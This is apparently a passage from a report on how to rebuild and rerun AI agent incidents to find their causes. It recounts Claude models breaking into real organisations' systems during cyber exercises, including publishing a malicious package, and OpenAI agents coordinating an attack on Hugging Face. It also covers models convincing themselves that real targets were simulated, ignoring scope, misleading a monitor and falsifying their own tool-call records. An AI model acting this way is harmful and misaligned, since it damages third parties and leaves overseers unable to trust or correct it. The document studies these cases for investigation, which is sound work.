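OpenAI's results in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) suggest one way to reconcile these findings. The study compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models that behaved well only for an examiner would have done better. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what the test was about. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

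If that is right, investigators need to know whether a rerun agent suspects a test and, if so, what it thinks the test is for. In the database task, an agent might delete db-east without further checks if it thinks the test is of efficiency, or refuse to delete anything if it thinks the test is of caution.

An agent that never mentions being tested may still have recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes training a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. It scored above 0.7 for every model, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models represent the difference internally, but not that they act on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate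 abilities. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

Mundane details can reveal that an environment is simulated. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents ran the life support of a simulated habitat. Some realised it was a simulation because the equipment readings started at zero and the timestamps counted up from zero. One recognised the simulation software from its sensor names. The researchers then ran the equipment for 24 simulated hours before each test, switched the timestamps to calendar dates and renamed the sensors. After these changes, the agents stopped calling their environment a simulation in their reports, though the researchers caution that this doesn't guarantee the agents believed it was real.

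A restored database could raise suspicion in the same way if every connection started at the same second. But the plausibility of the task may matter more than such details. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that, in models with public weights, suspicion depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was. An investigator who restores an actual task therefore has an advantage over a researcher who invents one, as long as the added warning or edited page doesn't make the task look contrived.

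Correcting every flaw wouldn't remove all suspicion, because models also see flaws that aren't there. GPT-6 Astra once argued that a file's fingerprint was fake because it had 63 characters instead of 64, but Souly and colleagues counted 64. They suggest the model may sometimes have used the supposed fakery to justify what it was going to do anyway.

A reconstruction also shouldn't aim to remove all suspicion. Models sometimes mistake real surroundings for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 did when it described the maintainer it was attacking as part of the exercise. If the original agent had such doubts, a rerun in which no agent has them is also inaccurate. Investigators need f in the worked calculation to match its value in the original world, but nobody can measure that value from a single run.

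### Does it matter if the agent never reads it?

Most reconstruction errors are arguably harmless, because an error can affect an agent's choices only if it shows up in an observation. A company's systems may contain millions of files, but the agent in the database incident read only a few pages of text. A wrong entry in a table that no agent opens does no damage. The replay guarantee given by Luan and colleagues rests on similar reasoning, since it doesn't require the software's inaccessible internals to match.

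The argument holds completely when investigators resample a single next action from its exact context. For a longer rerun, it holds only until an agent receives an observation that depends on the faulty part. The original agent may never have read that part, but a rerun agent might, especially in the condition that investigators changed. Suppose they restore db-west as an empty database because the original agent never looked at it. With the outdated wiki page, rerun agents go straight to db-east, and the error is harmless. With the corrected page, they look up db-west first. An agent that finds it empty may decide there is nothing to clean up there and delete db-east instead. It would then seem that correcting the page made little difference and that the agent was indifferent.

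An agent can depend indirectly on a file it never opens, because it may see the file's name in a folder listing or its size in a total. State that the original agent never read also affects whether that agent was careless, because it determines what a skipped check would have shown.

Investigators can still limit how far a known error could have shifted the result. If a share r of reruns give the agent any observation that depends on the faulty state, the error can change the measured deletion rate by at most r, because the agent cannot distinguish the rebuilt world from the original before that observation. For example, if this happens in 3% of the reruns without a warning and 12% of those with one, a measured effect of 50 points could be wrong by at most 3 + 12 = 15 points, so the true effect would be between 35 and 65 points. If it happens in no run in either condition, even a large error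 in that state is very unlikely to have affected the result. The limit covers only errors that investigators know about, and it assumes enough runs to estimate r well.

Some errors in a reconstruction are harmless even when the agent reads them. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated settings, varying 12 features of the setting. Changing the names of the tags in which the models were told to write their reasoning made very little difference. Instructions had some of the largest effects, particularly those that gave the model a goal, told it to avoid actions people would disapprove of, or encouraged it to act independently.

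The effect of irrelevant material was harder to predict. Adding it made Anthropic's models misbehave more often and Meta's less often, with almost no effect on Google's and mixed results for OpenAI's. Investigators who strip an incident down to its essential files may therefore change the result, and they can't assume the change will go in the same direction for another company's model.

An imperfect copy can also be useful for purposes other than finding the cause. OpenAI built tests from failures it had seen in a long-running model, and found that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in real use. Such a test only has to provoke the same kind of failure. A test in which the agent deletes db-east for a different reason could still help a developer train a more careful model, but it would give an investigator the wrong explanation for the original deletion.

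## What did the reruns of the 2026 Claude incidents show?

In July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of about 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent tries to get into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake in another company's test environment had given them access. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents. A second account, on 9 September, added a January case that the first search had missed.

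| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to reach a security company's database. | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | Lost its practice target, then broke into an unrelated organisation's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
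| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name and took data from it | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's service stopped responding |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Made its own practice target unreachable by accident, then broke into an outside machine | The model used up its token budget |

The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. None of the instructions said which systems were in scope.

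These incidents are separate from the AISI test in which Mythos 5 attacked a software maintainer. AISI's testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Two accounts, six weeks apart

In the July account, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. The harness is the software around the model. Anthropic pointed out that the instructions had ruled out internet access and that such exercises often include realistic details, so the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were simulated.

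Some facts in the same account did not fit this explanation well. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, then convinced itself that it would not be one, partly because the computers' clocks showed a date in 2026. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but carried on.

In September, Anthropic attributed the incidents to two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic also said it should not have relied solely on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

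The model's written reasoning can also mislead an automated monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

### How Anthropic rebuilt the situation

Nobody restored the outside world for these reruns. PyPI had removed the package within an hour, and the investigators could hardly let a model break into the same companies again. Anthropic worked mainly from the transcripts:

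| Method | What supplied the outside world |
|---|---|
| Show a fresh copy of the model one tool result at a time | The recorded result, without its context |
| Stop the transcript and ask the model a question | The recorded context |
| Resample one turn | The recorded context, often with an edit |
| Resample several turns | The recorded or edited context, then tool results written by a Claude model |
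| Run a new exercise from the beginning | A simulated internet |

### Did Mythos 5 know that the internet was real?

Anthropic first checked whether the model could recognise evidence that it was dealing with real systems. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident by itself, and they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the original run, the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, or in about 1% of actions. It described the results as part of the simulation in 72% of actions and didn't address whether they were real in the other 27%.

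The two figures are not quite comparable, because the researchers asked the fresh copies a question that nobody had asked the original model. But leaving out the actions in which the original model didn't address that question raises the 1% only to about 1.5%. A bigger problem is that the fresh copies hadn't read the instructions, which said there was no internet access. Even an unbiased agent that trusted those instructions would have called fewer results real. The comparison therefore shows that the context changed how the model interpreted the evidence, but not how much of that change came from a bias toward finishing the task.

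Anthropic tested the belief more directly with resampling experiments. It restarted the run at action 58, when the model was still exploring what it could reach, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package, and let the model continue for five turns each time. Just before each point, the researchers edited or added a turn to make the surroundings look more real or more simulated, for example by including real or fake certificate details.

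At action 67, evidence of reality raised the share of continuations in which Mythos 5 said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of continuations from that point, whichever evidence it saw. If it had gone ahead only because it thought nothing was real, evidence of reality should have lowered that 45%.

In another version, Anthropic added a plainer one-line message to the previous tool result, stating that the server was a live host on the public internet and not an emulation or a replica. The model's rate of uploading the package by its original route fell to 0%, but in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

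The model avoided a target it had been told was real, but it accepted a substantial risk that a target was real as long as it could still describe the target as simulated. This behavior could reasonably be called reckless, and it fits neither pure ignorance nor complete indifference. The 88% includes hedged statements, such as that the registry looked real or was "a very complete simulation", so the cues may have left the model far from certain.

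The plain message also has a weakness, because real servers don't normally display a statement that they are not replicas. The model may have taken the message as a rule of the exercise rather than as evidence about the world. Its search for a simulated alternative is consistent with either interpretation.

Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where a model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, these tools detected an internal signal that it was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools can produce false descriptions.

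### When the investigators asked, and how

Anthropic stopped the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The answers changed greatly over the 1,881 actions:

| Point in the run | Share of answers that acknowledged a possible real effect |
|---|---|
| Soon after committing to publish the package (about action 70) | About 88% at the peak |
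| Until about action 170 | About 60% |
| Action 250 | About 15% |
| From there until the first summary (about action 870) | About 5–25% |
| Between the first and second summaries, including publication (about action 1,400) | Near zero |
| After the second summary (about action 1,690) | About 40%, then about 30% |

When asked as it chose the plan, the model usually acknowledged that it might be doing harm. An investigator who asked only at the moment of publication would have concluded that it was unaware of this possibility.

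The summaries shortened the model's context during the run. Acknowledgement fell to almost nothing after the first summary and jumped after the second, although nothing outside the model had changed at those moments. Anthropic does not identify what in the summaries caused these changes, which are a further reason to preserve the exact summaries.

The wording of the question also affected how often the model acknowledged harm, which rose from 13% to 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. When the model conceded some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the concession and said the environment was certainly simulated, and it stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered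 it to 1–2%.

Another experiment added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| Turns between the reminder and the resampled action | Continuations in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, in which the model's recent activity seems to make it continue despite an instruction it would otherwise obey. The same pattern appeared in the Opus 4.7 and research model transcripts. Momentum may also have affected how Mythos 5 interpreted new evidence, because each further step made the explanation that it was in a simulation more convenient.

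The edited transcript offers another explanation, however. If the turns after the reminder came from the original run, the model that wrote them had never seen the reminder. The resampled model would then read a history in which it appeared to have ignored a clear instruction several times. This false history could itself make further disobedience more likely. Researchers could separate the two explanations by inserting the reminder and having the model write all the later turns afresh.

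### The research model's stop

In the July account, Anthropic was encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without prompting once it recognised a real company. Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately, but the reruns made the research model's behaviour much less reassuring.

Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had recognised the company and let it continue for up to ten actions. It backed away in only 5.5% of the continuations. The researchers then changed either the evidence or the first words of the model's reasoning:

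| Change | Continuations in which the model backed away |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company details edited to look fictitious | 0% |
| Reasoning starts by saying that the target is real | 100% |
| Reasoning starts with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning starts by saying that the internet is simulated | 0% |

The model's conclusion about reality clearly affected its behaviour. But even the neutral opening produced a higher rate (14%) than no opening (5.5%), so putting any words into the reasoning may have had some effect. The other two openings are therefore most fairly compared with the neutral one.

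The model might have stopped eventually, even though it rarely stopped within ten actions. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance that it had stopped after n stretches would be 1 − 0.945ⁿ, or about 43% after 100 actions and just over half after 130. If its decisions were strongly correlated instead, a model that had continued once might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

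The model's earlier mistake, concluding that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet, was less of an accident. It had spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and found mixed evidence. The security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public storage site was missing and some replies arrived implausibly fast. When Anthropic replayed this stretch, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

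A separate copy of the research model judged that 66% of the evidence pointed to the real internet, while the model had judged in its original reasoning that only 31% of the same evidence did. This comparison is better than the one for Mythos 5 because the research model was explicitly considering at the time whether the environment was real. The research model also admitted its bias more readily than Mythos 5. When asked follow-up questions, it always conceded at least some bias, and in 28% of its answers it changed its mind and said that the environment was real.

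### Real, but was it allowed?

Opus 4.7 had a different false belief. When Anthropic asked, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the company's system. It thought the organisers of the exercise had most likely made an arrangement with a real company.

Evidence that the company was real should therefore have made little difference, and it didn't:

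| Added to the context | Continuations in which the model acted against the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 69% |
| A registration record for a business several years old | About 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | About 23%, nearly all of them only reading data |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The fall after the notice suggests that Opus 4.7 would often have held back if it had known that it lacked permission. This favours ignorance as the explanation, but the model was also careless. Only 1.5% of reruns contained reasoning that questioned who owned the system or whether the model had permission.

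When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it had no authorisation. This is weak evidence of what the model believed during the attack, because the question suggested the answer.

If investigators had varied only how real the company looked, they would have missed all this. The agent would have attacked at the same rate in every version, and the investigators might have concluded that nothing could deter it.

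### Accidents in the test environment

Several events outside the models shaped the incidents. The research model was working on its task as intended until the test environment shut down its target, a practice machine set to run for only 24 hours. The model then searched for the missing machine and reached the internet. In a reconstruction without the time limit, it would probably have kept attacking the practice machine.

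The research model also had no approved way to give up. Anthropic added an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if it had a valid reason to think that a fault in the environment made the task impossible. With this instruction, the model abandoned the task within four turns in every continuation that started from the loss of the target, and within ten turns in 40% of those that started from its deliberation about the internet. The lack of an approved way to stop was therefore an important condition of the incident, and restoring the target machine alone would not reveal it.

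The early version of Opus 4.6 had an abort command, but it didn't work because of a fault in Anthropic's software. The model had accidentally given its target the same network address as another machine, recognised that the task was now impossible, and tried to abort. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. A rerun with a working abort command might end before any harm occurred, making the incident look inexplicable. Anthropic did not resample this incident, partly because it discovered the incident later and partly because the model was an early version with different training.

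Other programs also left misleading evidence. Anthropic believes the 15 systems that installed the Mythos 5 package all belonged to security companies that examine new packages. The model took their activity as a scripted part of the exercise. In the Opus 4.7 case, the real company's database already contained users with names such as "ctf@example.com" (CTF stands for capture the flag). Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left them there. These names could easily have looked to Opus 4.7 like proof that the company was part of the exercise, so an investigator who restored a copy of the database without them would remove a possible cause of the mistake.

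### The simulated replica

Resampling starts from a transcript in which the model is already heading toward harm. To test whether models would do so without that starting point, Anthropic built new exercises on a realistic but simulated internet. An automated auditor created the environment, including messages from people. The flag was outside the stated scope, so a model that followed the rules could not succeed.

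In 82% of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

Every model that did severe harm in these runs had expressed a belief that the situation was fake in some way. In 76% of the harmful Mythos 5 runs, the model treated everything as simulated. In the other 24%, it thought the infrastructure was real but the people or companies it met were bots or actors.

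In the replica, these models were right. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't remove this problem, which makes the 82% hard to interpret. During the real incident, Mythos 5 held to a false conclusion against strong evidence. A model that wrote the same words in the replica could have been reasoning with equal bias or accurately reading clumsy messages written by a language model, and the rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

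The replica helps with the momentum problem because its runs don't begin with somebody else's harmful actions. Mythos 5 still did harm in most of them, so its behaviour in the resampled transcripts was probably not just a continuation of the harmful actions already in them. Resampling and the replica have different weaknesses, and the results of both suggest that Mythos 5 was unusually willing to take harmful actions in exercises of this kind.

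The exact rates are less reliable. The auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, so Anthropic expects them to be higher than a fixed environment would produce. AISI's simulated exercises produced a much lower rate for Mythos 5.1, 0.3%, although AISI counted only attempts to deliver malicious code. Language models also did most of the grading in Anthropic's experiments, and researchers couldn't check every result. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than single rates. In one experiment on action 67, for example, Mythos 5 acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of continuations, while in another, which used a different measure, it went ahead on the next turn about 77% of the time.

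Anthropic also had two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, continue the old transcripts. Opus 5 never went ahead at action 67 of the Mythos 5 transcript, but it almost always did at the point where the research model began to engage its target's neighbours. Mythos 5.1 held back in about 75–85% of continuations from each of the three incidents that Anthropic resampled. Each test lasted only one turn and began partway through another model's run, so the results are weak evidence of what either model would have done from the beginning.

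### What can outsiders redo?

Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can build on its analysis. It withheld the transcripts of the other two incidents reported in July to protect the affected organisations. Anyone can use the published transcript to check how the model's reasoning treated each piece of evidence, or to show the tool results to another model one at a time. Researchers with access to Mythos 5 can also edit the context and resample the next action.

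Some parts of the reruns are harder for outsiders to repeat. The original model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. When Anthropic tested the safeguards of three released models on the incident transcripts, all of them triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, which include the instructions. An outsider who submits a transcript to an ordinary Claude model is therefore likely to be blocked before seeing the model's next action. Repeating the interpretability tests requires access to the model's internal activity.

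Redactions could also affect the result. In July, Anthropic promised a lightly redacted version of the transcript. A placeholder in place of a real company's name may look artificial to a model judging whether its surroundings are real. In the research model's case, making the company's details look fictitious reduced the rate of backing away from 5.5% to 0%.

Anthropic has also agreed to let METR independently investigate all four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident periods and to employees, who may share confidential information. The July plan included permission to sample from the models involved, which METR needs to repeat the resampling. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR researchers were getting the same access to internal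 systems as employees.

METR's 20 October publication, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), has a different subject and assesses a report that Anthropic wrote in August. The reviewers worked from that report alone and did not have the newer access.

### METR's investigation of the OpenAI incident

METR had already investigated another company's incident that summer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a hacking benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 joined the attack. The Decoder reported that soon after OpenAI disclosed the incident, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind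 the most serious ones.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

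About 95% of the agents ran a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls an internal-only research prototype, and the investigators could not rerun it. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated, encrypted and restricted the model after the incident, so that even its own researchers could not query it. This rules out resampling, although restricting a model that has just attacked another company is understandable. The investigators did have GPT-5.6 Sol, which the other 5% of the agents ran, but they used it to analyse the transcripts and describe no reruns with it.

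The transcripts partly show whether the agents acted out of ignorance. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task and sometimes questioned whether it was ethical, but very rarely held back. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. This is more direct evidence against ignorance than anything in the Mythos 5 reasoning, because these agents stated the problem without explaining it away.

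Investigators can't tell from reading alone which conditions were necessary. The agents might have stayed out if their tasks had been solvable, or if nobody else had joined. To find out, they would need to change one of these conditions and sample again. Whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances was outside the scope agreed with OpenAI.

Anthropic tested its own models in a simplified version of the incident, which included an impossible task and a board with notes from other agents. None of the eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in scoring attacked it in 38% of runs. This is some evidence that such training can contribute to this kind of attack, but it doesn't show what caused the behaviour of OpenAI's model.

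Even with the original model, a faithful rerun would be difficult. Each agent's actions depended on what others had posted by then, and the transcripts did not record when individual actions happened. Wijk and colleagues estimated these times from moments when an agent saw a clock reading. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The board received roughly ten messages or files a minute on average, so even a 12-second error could add or remove a couple of messages from what an agent saw.

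Some of the record was also missing or false. The first 285 or so transcripts OpenAI supplied contained only about 30% of the activity related to the attack, and the investigators got a nearly complete set only on their third visit. Resets of the agents' containers had erased a further 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had tampered with their own tool calls, so that the record showed a false result or a command that never ran. Someone who reran such a command would get a different result from the recorded one and might wrongly blame the reconstruction. Wijk and colleagues found only small tests of this kind, but they can't rule out subtler tampering.

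There was so much text that the investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, much as Anthropic's monitor had accepted Mythos 5's reasoning. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive.

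## How can a reconstruction be checked?

Investigators should check a reconstruction before they use it to test any explanation. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work, because a reconstruction that fails those isn't worth testing further. Investigators should also decide in advance what counts as passing, since almost any difference is easy to explain away afterward.

### Repeat the recorded commands

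The check that takes the least work is to have a program run the agent's recorded commands in the rebuilt world and compare each output with the log, without calling the model. This is similar to the test of whether a transcript is reproducible. For the database incident, the program would search the project's files, open the wiki page and request the details of db-east. If the response shows no open connections instead of 40, the rebuilt world lacks the best warning the agent had. Every command has to run against a copy because the last one deletes a database.

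The result depends heavily on what investigators compare. When Liu and Lu repeated the recorded code of 71 failed runs, the number that matched varied as follows:

| What had to match | Original settings | Random number generator reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test results | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 | 70 |
| Test results only | 70 | 70 |

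The loosest check passed 70 runs with either setting, so it couldn't detect the four runs whose database contents differed. Liu and Lu recommend reporting the result at each level instead of a single verdict. They also keep "unknown" separate from "match" and "difference", and use it for the one run that didn't finish even with a ten-minute limit.

A check can miss a failed reconstruction or reject an accurate one. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored a simulated set of apps by copying its old database files back, the software kept using the databases it already held in memory. It gave no error message, and only a comparison of the contents exposed the problem. In Liu and Lu's work, ten accurate reconstructions would have failed the check if they had exported the databases after the benchmark's grading program ran, because the export tool was by then reading from the wrong database.

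Investigators can test a check by planting errors. Pakhomov and Nijkamp made 45 small changes to saved states, such as altering one cell of a grid, and their comparison detected all 45. An investigator could similarly change the 40 connections to 39 and see whether the program detects the change. But planted errors test only the parts of the world that the snapshot contains.

### Rerun the incident unchanged

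If the outputs match, the next step is to let the model act again with nothing changed. ZenML's *Replay and improve*, the documentation for a tool that replays agent runs, advises developers to compare a rerun containing one change with this unchanged rerun, not with the original run, because both reruns went through the same restoration. If the unchanged rerun doesn't match the original, developers should distrust the comparison and look for the cause of the mismatch.

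If an agent deletes db-east half the time regardless of the edit, an unchanged rerun and a changed run will end differently half the time. ZenML also claims that once the unchanged rerun matches, any difference in the changed run comes from the change, which is too strong for one run of each. Even five unchanged reruns leave a lot of doubt. Canale and Soulis accepted a failed run as stable if at most one of five unchanged reruns succeeded, but a run that actually succeeds 40% of the time would pass that test about a third of the time. Occasionally accepting an unstable run matters less in a benchmark with 62 failures than in an investigation of a single failure.

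Suppose investigators rerun the database incident 20 times and the agent never deletes db-east. If the true deletion rate in the rebuilt world is p, the chance of seeing no deletions in n reruns is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the one at which the chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 20 reruns produces a deletion, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the deletion rate is about 14%. With no deletions in 100 reruns, the bound is about 3%, and with none in 300 it is about 1%.

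Twenty reruns without a deletion therefore show that deletion isn't common in the rebuilt world, but the reconstruction may still be accurate, because deletion may have been rare in the original world too. Rare actions are likely to come to investigators' attention because investigators study incidents that have already happened. If a company gives an agent 10,000 similar tasks, and each carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous deletion, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. Even a perfect reconstruction would almost never reproduce that disaster. The research model's decision to stop was more common, recurring in 5.5% of continuations, but it would still be missing from about a third of all sets of 20 reruns.

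Investigators can distinguish a rare action from a bad reconstruction by checking whether the reruns repeat the ordinary steps that came before the action. If 19 of 20 rerun agents open the same wiki page as the original agent, that suggests the reconstruction is sound up to that point. If none does, a link or a search result may be missing from the rebuilt world.

Investigators can also resample from the recorded context that ended with "go ahead", without rebuilding the world. If the model proposes the deletion in 60% of those samples, the deletion was a common choice at that point. The 20 reruns must then have departed from the original path earlier, and investigators can find out where by restarting from successive steps.

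Reproducing the harm doesn't prove that a reconstruction is accurate. A rebuilt db-east with no connections would make the deletion easier to reproduce, because the agent would have less reason to hesitate. Reruns may also fail differently from the original incident. In one of the web tasks that Luan and colleagues studied, three reruns began identically and then gave three different unsupported answers. The researchers didn't count such runs as reproductions, even when they belonged to the same broad category of failure.

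A company can test its restoration method before any incident occurs. It saves the state of an ordinary run partway through and lets the run continue, then restores the saved state, runs from there, and compares the two continuations. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call the measured rate of agreement a replay certificate and want researchers to publish it. They also want researchers to use a fixed program in place of the model, so that the model's randomness doesn't affect the comparison. After an incident, this test isn't possible because the original run has ended and can't be continued. Comparing restored copies with one another isn't enough, because in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment the copies agreed and were still wrong.

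### Can a judge tell the copies from the originals?

Investigators can compare a reconstructed output with the original only if the log contains the original. If a rerun agent asks for the details of db-west, or asks the colleague a new question, the log has no answer to compare. Investigators can still test whether the invented answer looks real by mixing such answers with genuine ones and asking a judge to tell them apart.

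Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, ran a test like this on real coding sessions. They cut each session partway through and had a language model write the user's later messages and the tool results, while the agent under study responded. The same language model then compared each finished transcript with other real sessions and chose the more realistic of each pair. The continuations won 42% of their comparisons. The baseline for that figure is 43% rather than 50%, because the unaltered versions of the same sessions won 43% of theirs. Transcripts that a model had invented from the beginning won 29%.

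Rebuilt tool results should seem real to a judge about as often as the originals in the unaltered sessions do, because even genuine results don't always convince one. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, for example, attributed only 79% of the incident's original tool results to real systems.

Lim and Neo also checked that neither misbehaviour by the agent nor transcript length gave the simulations away. A third of the real comparison sessions contained misbehaviour, and cutting the transcripts to equal lengths hardly changed the result. However, each continuation followed a genuine opening, and 92% of the variation in scores came from differences between the ten original sessions, so the judge may have been responding mainly to the genuine openings. An investigator should therefore show the judge only the rebuilt observations, alongside real ones from the same service.

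The judge should see two items at a time. *OSynth* (2026), a paper on a collection of synthetic meeting transcripts, reports that a model shown one transcript at a time called 91 out of 100 "real", although half were synthetic. An investigator who showed that model only rebuilt material would overestimate how realistic it was.

The most relevant judge of a reconstruction's realism is the model that investigators plan to rerun, since its suspicions could alter its behaviour. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, had models compare simulated safety tests with transcripts of real use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the simulation more realistic in 10% of pairs, and GPT-5.5 in 1%. Ahlqvist and colleagues point out that a model's unprompted remarks give a lower bound on its awareness of being tested, while its answer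 to a direct question is probably closer to an upper bound. A model that recognises a simulation when asked may not have noticed it during the task.

Next, they had each model criticise the simulation as it unfolded, and had the simulator revise its messages in response. This raised the figures to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and 6% for GPT-5.5, but it also changed the situations tested. GPT-5.5's most worrying behaviour had largely been drastic action when it faced documented wrongdoing and a blunt order to stand down, with nobody to turn to. The revised tests never combined these three conditions.

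Investigators who edit a reconstruction until it looks natural could make the same mistake. Forty connections to a supposed test database look odd, and a judge might well mark them as fake, but they are part of the incident. A response with four connections would be wrong, even though it would look more natural.

### Build every plausible world

Two different reconstructions can pass the same checks. Liu and Lu made two reconstructions of a run that included 20 logins. Both reproduced the original's printed output, database changes and test results. But the logins produced 20 different access tokens in the first version and the same token every time in the second. The comparison of printed output missed this because the program printed only the first token. The original run's logs contain a single token, which agrees with the second version.

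Liu and Lu then ran a short program that logged out with the latest token and tried to change the user's playlists with the first one. This worked in the version with 20 tokens. In the other version, logging out had cancelled the only token, so the service refused the change. An agent continuing the run could have met an error in one version and not in the other. They chose this case for what it could explain, so it doesn't show how often such differences occur.

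When investigators can't determine which version of the outside world is correct, they can build each one and see whether the verdict stays the same. Suppose the log in the database incident kept only the first 2,000 characters of the wiki page, and the company has since lost the page's old revisions. The surviving text lists db-east as the test database. An engineer remembers adding a line at the bottom, "db-east may be live, check before deleting", but doesn't remember whether this was before or after the incident.

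The investigators build one world with the line and one without it. They run the agent 100 times in each, starting just before it opens the page. Here are two results they might get:

| | Deletions without the warning | Deletions with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| First possible result | 70 | 65 |
| Second possible result | 70 | 10 |

In the first result, the agent usually deletes db-east in both worlds. The investigators can conclude that the warning would have done little to prevent the deletion, so it hardly matters whether it was there.

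With the second result, the verdict depends on the missing line. If the page had no warning, the agent probably acted out of ignorance, and a warning would have prevented most deletions. If the warning was there, the original agent had it in context when it deleted the database, so it must have overlooked it or gone ahead regardless. The two worlds differ only in the warning, so comparing them also measures its effect. The gaps in the record that cause the most trouble are therefore also the most likely to hide part of the cause.

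The deletion itself is some evidence that the warning was absent, because in the second result it is seven times as likely without the warning. Investigators who at first thought the warning was equally likely to be present or absent should now put the chance that it was absent at 87.5%. If the engineer had been 90% sure that the warning was already there, that chance would be only about 44%. Another record would be much better evidence. Many logs that omit the text of a request still record its length, and a request that was longer by exactly the length of the warning would be strong evidence that the model received it.

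Ten unknown facts with two possible values each would give 1,024 worlds, but investigators don't need to build them all. They can ignore facts that don't affect what the rerun agents observe, then start with the most and least incriminating combinations of the rest. If the verdict is the same in both, it probably holds for the combinations in between, although facts can interact. For example, a vague warning might matter only to an agent that has also seen the 40 connections.

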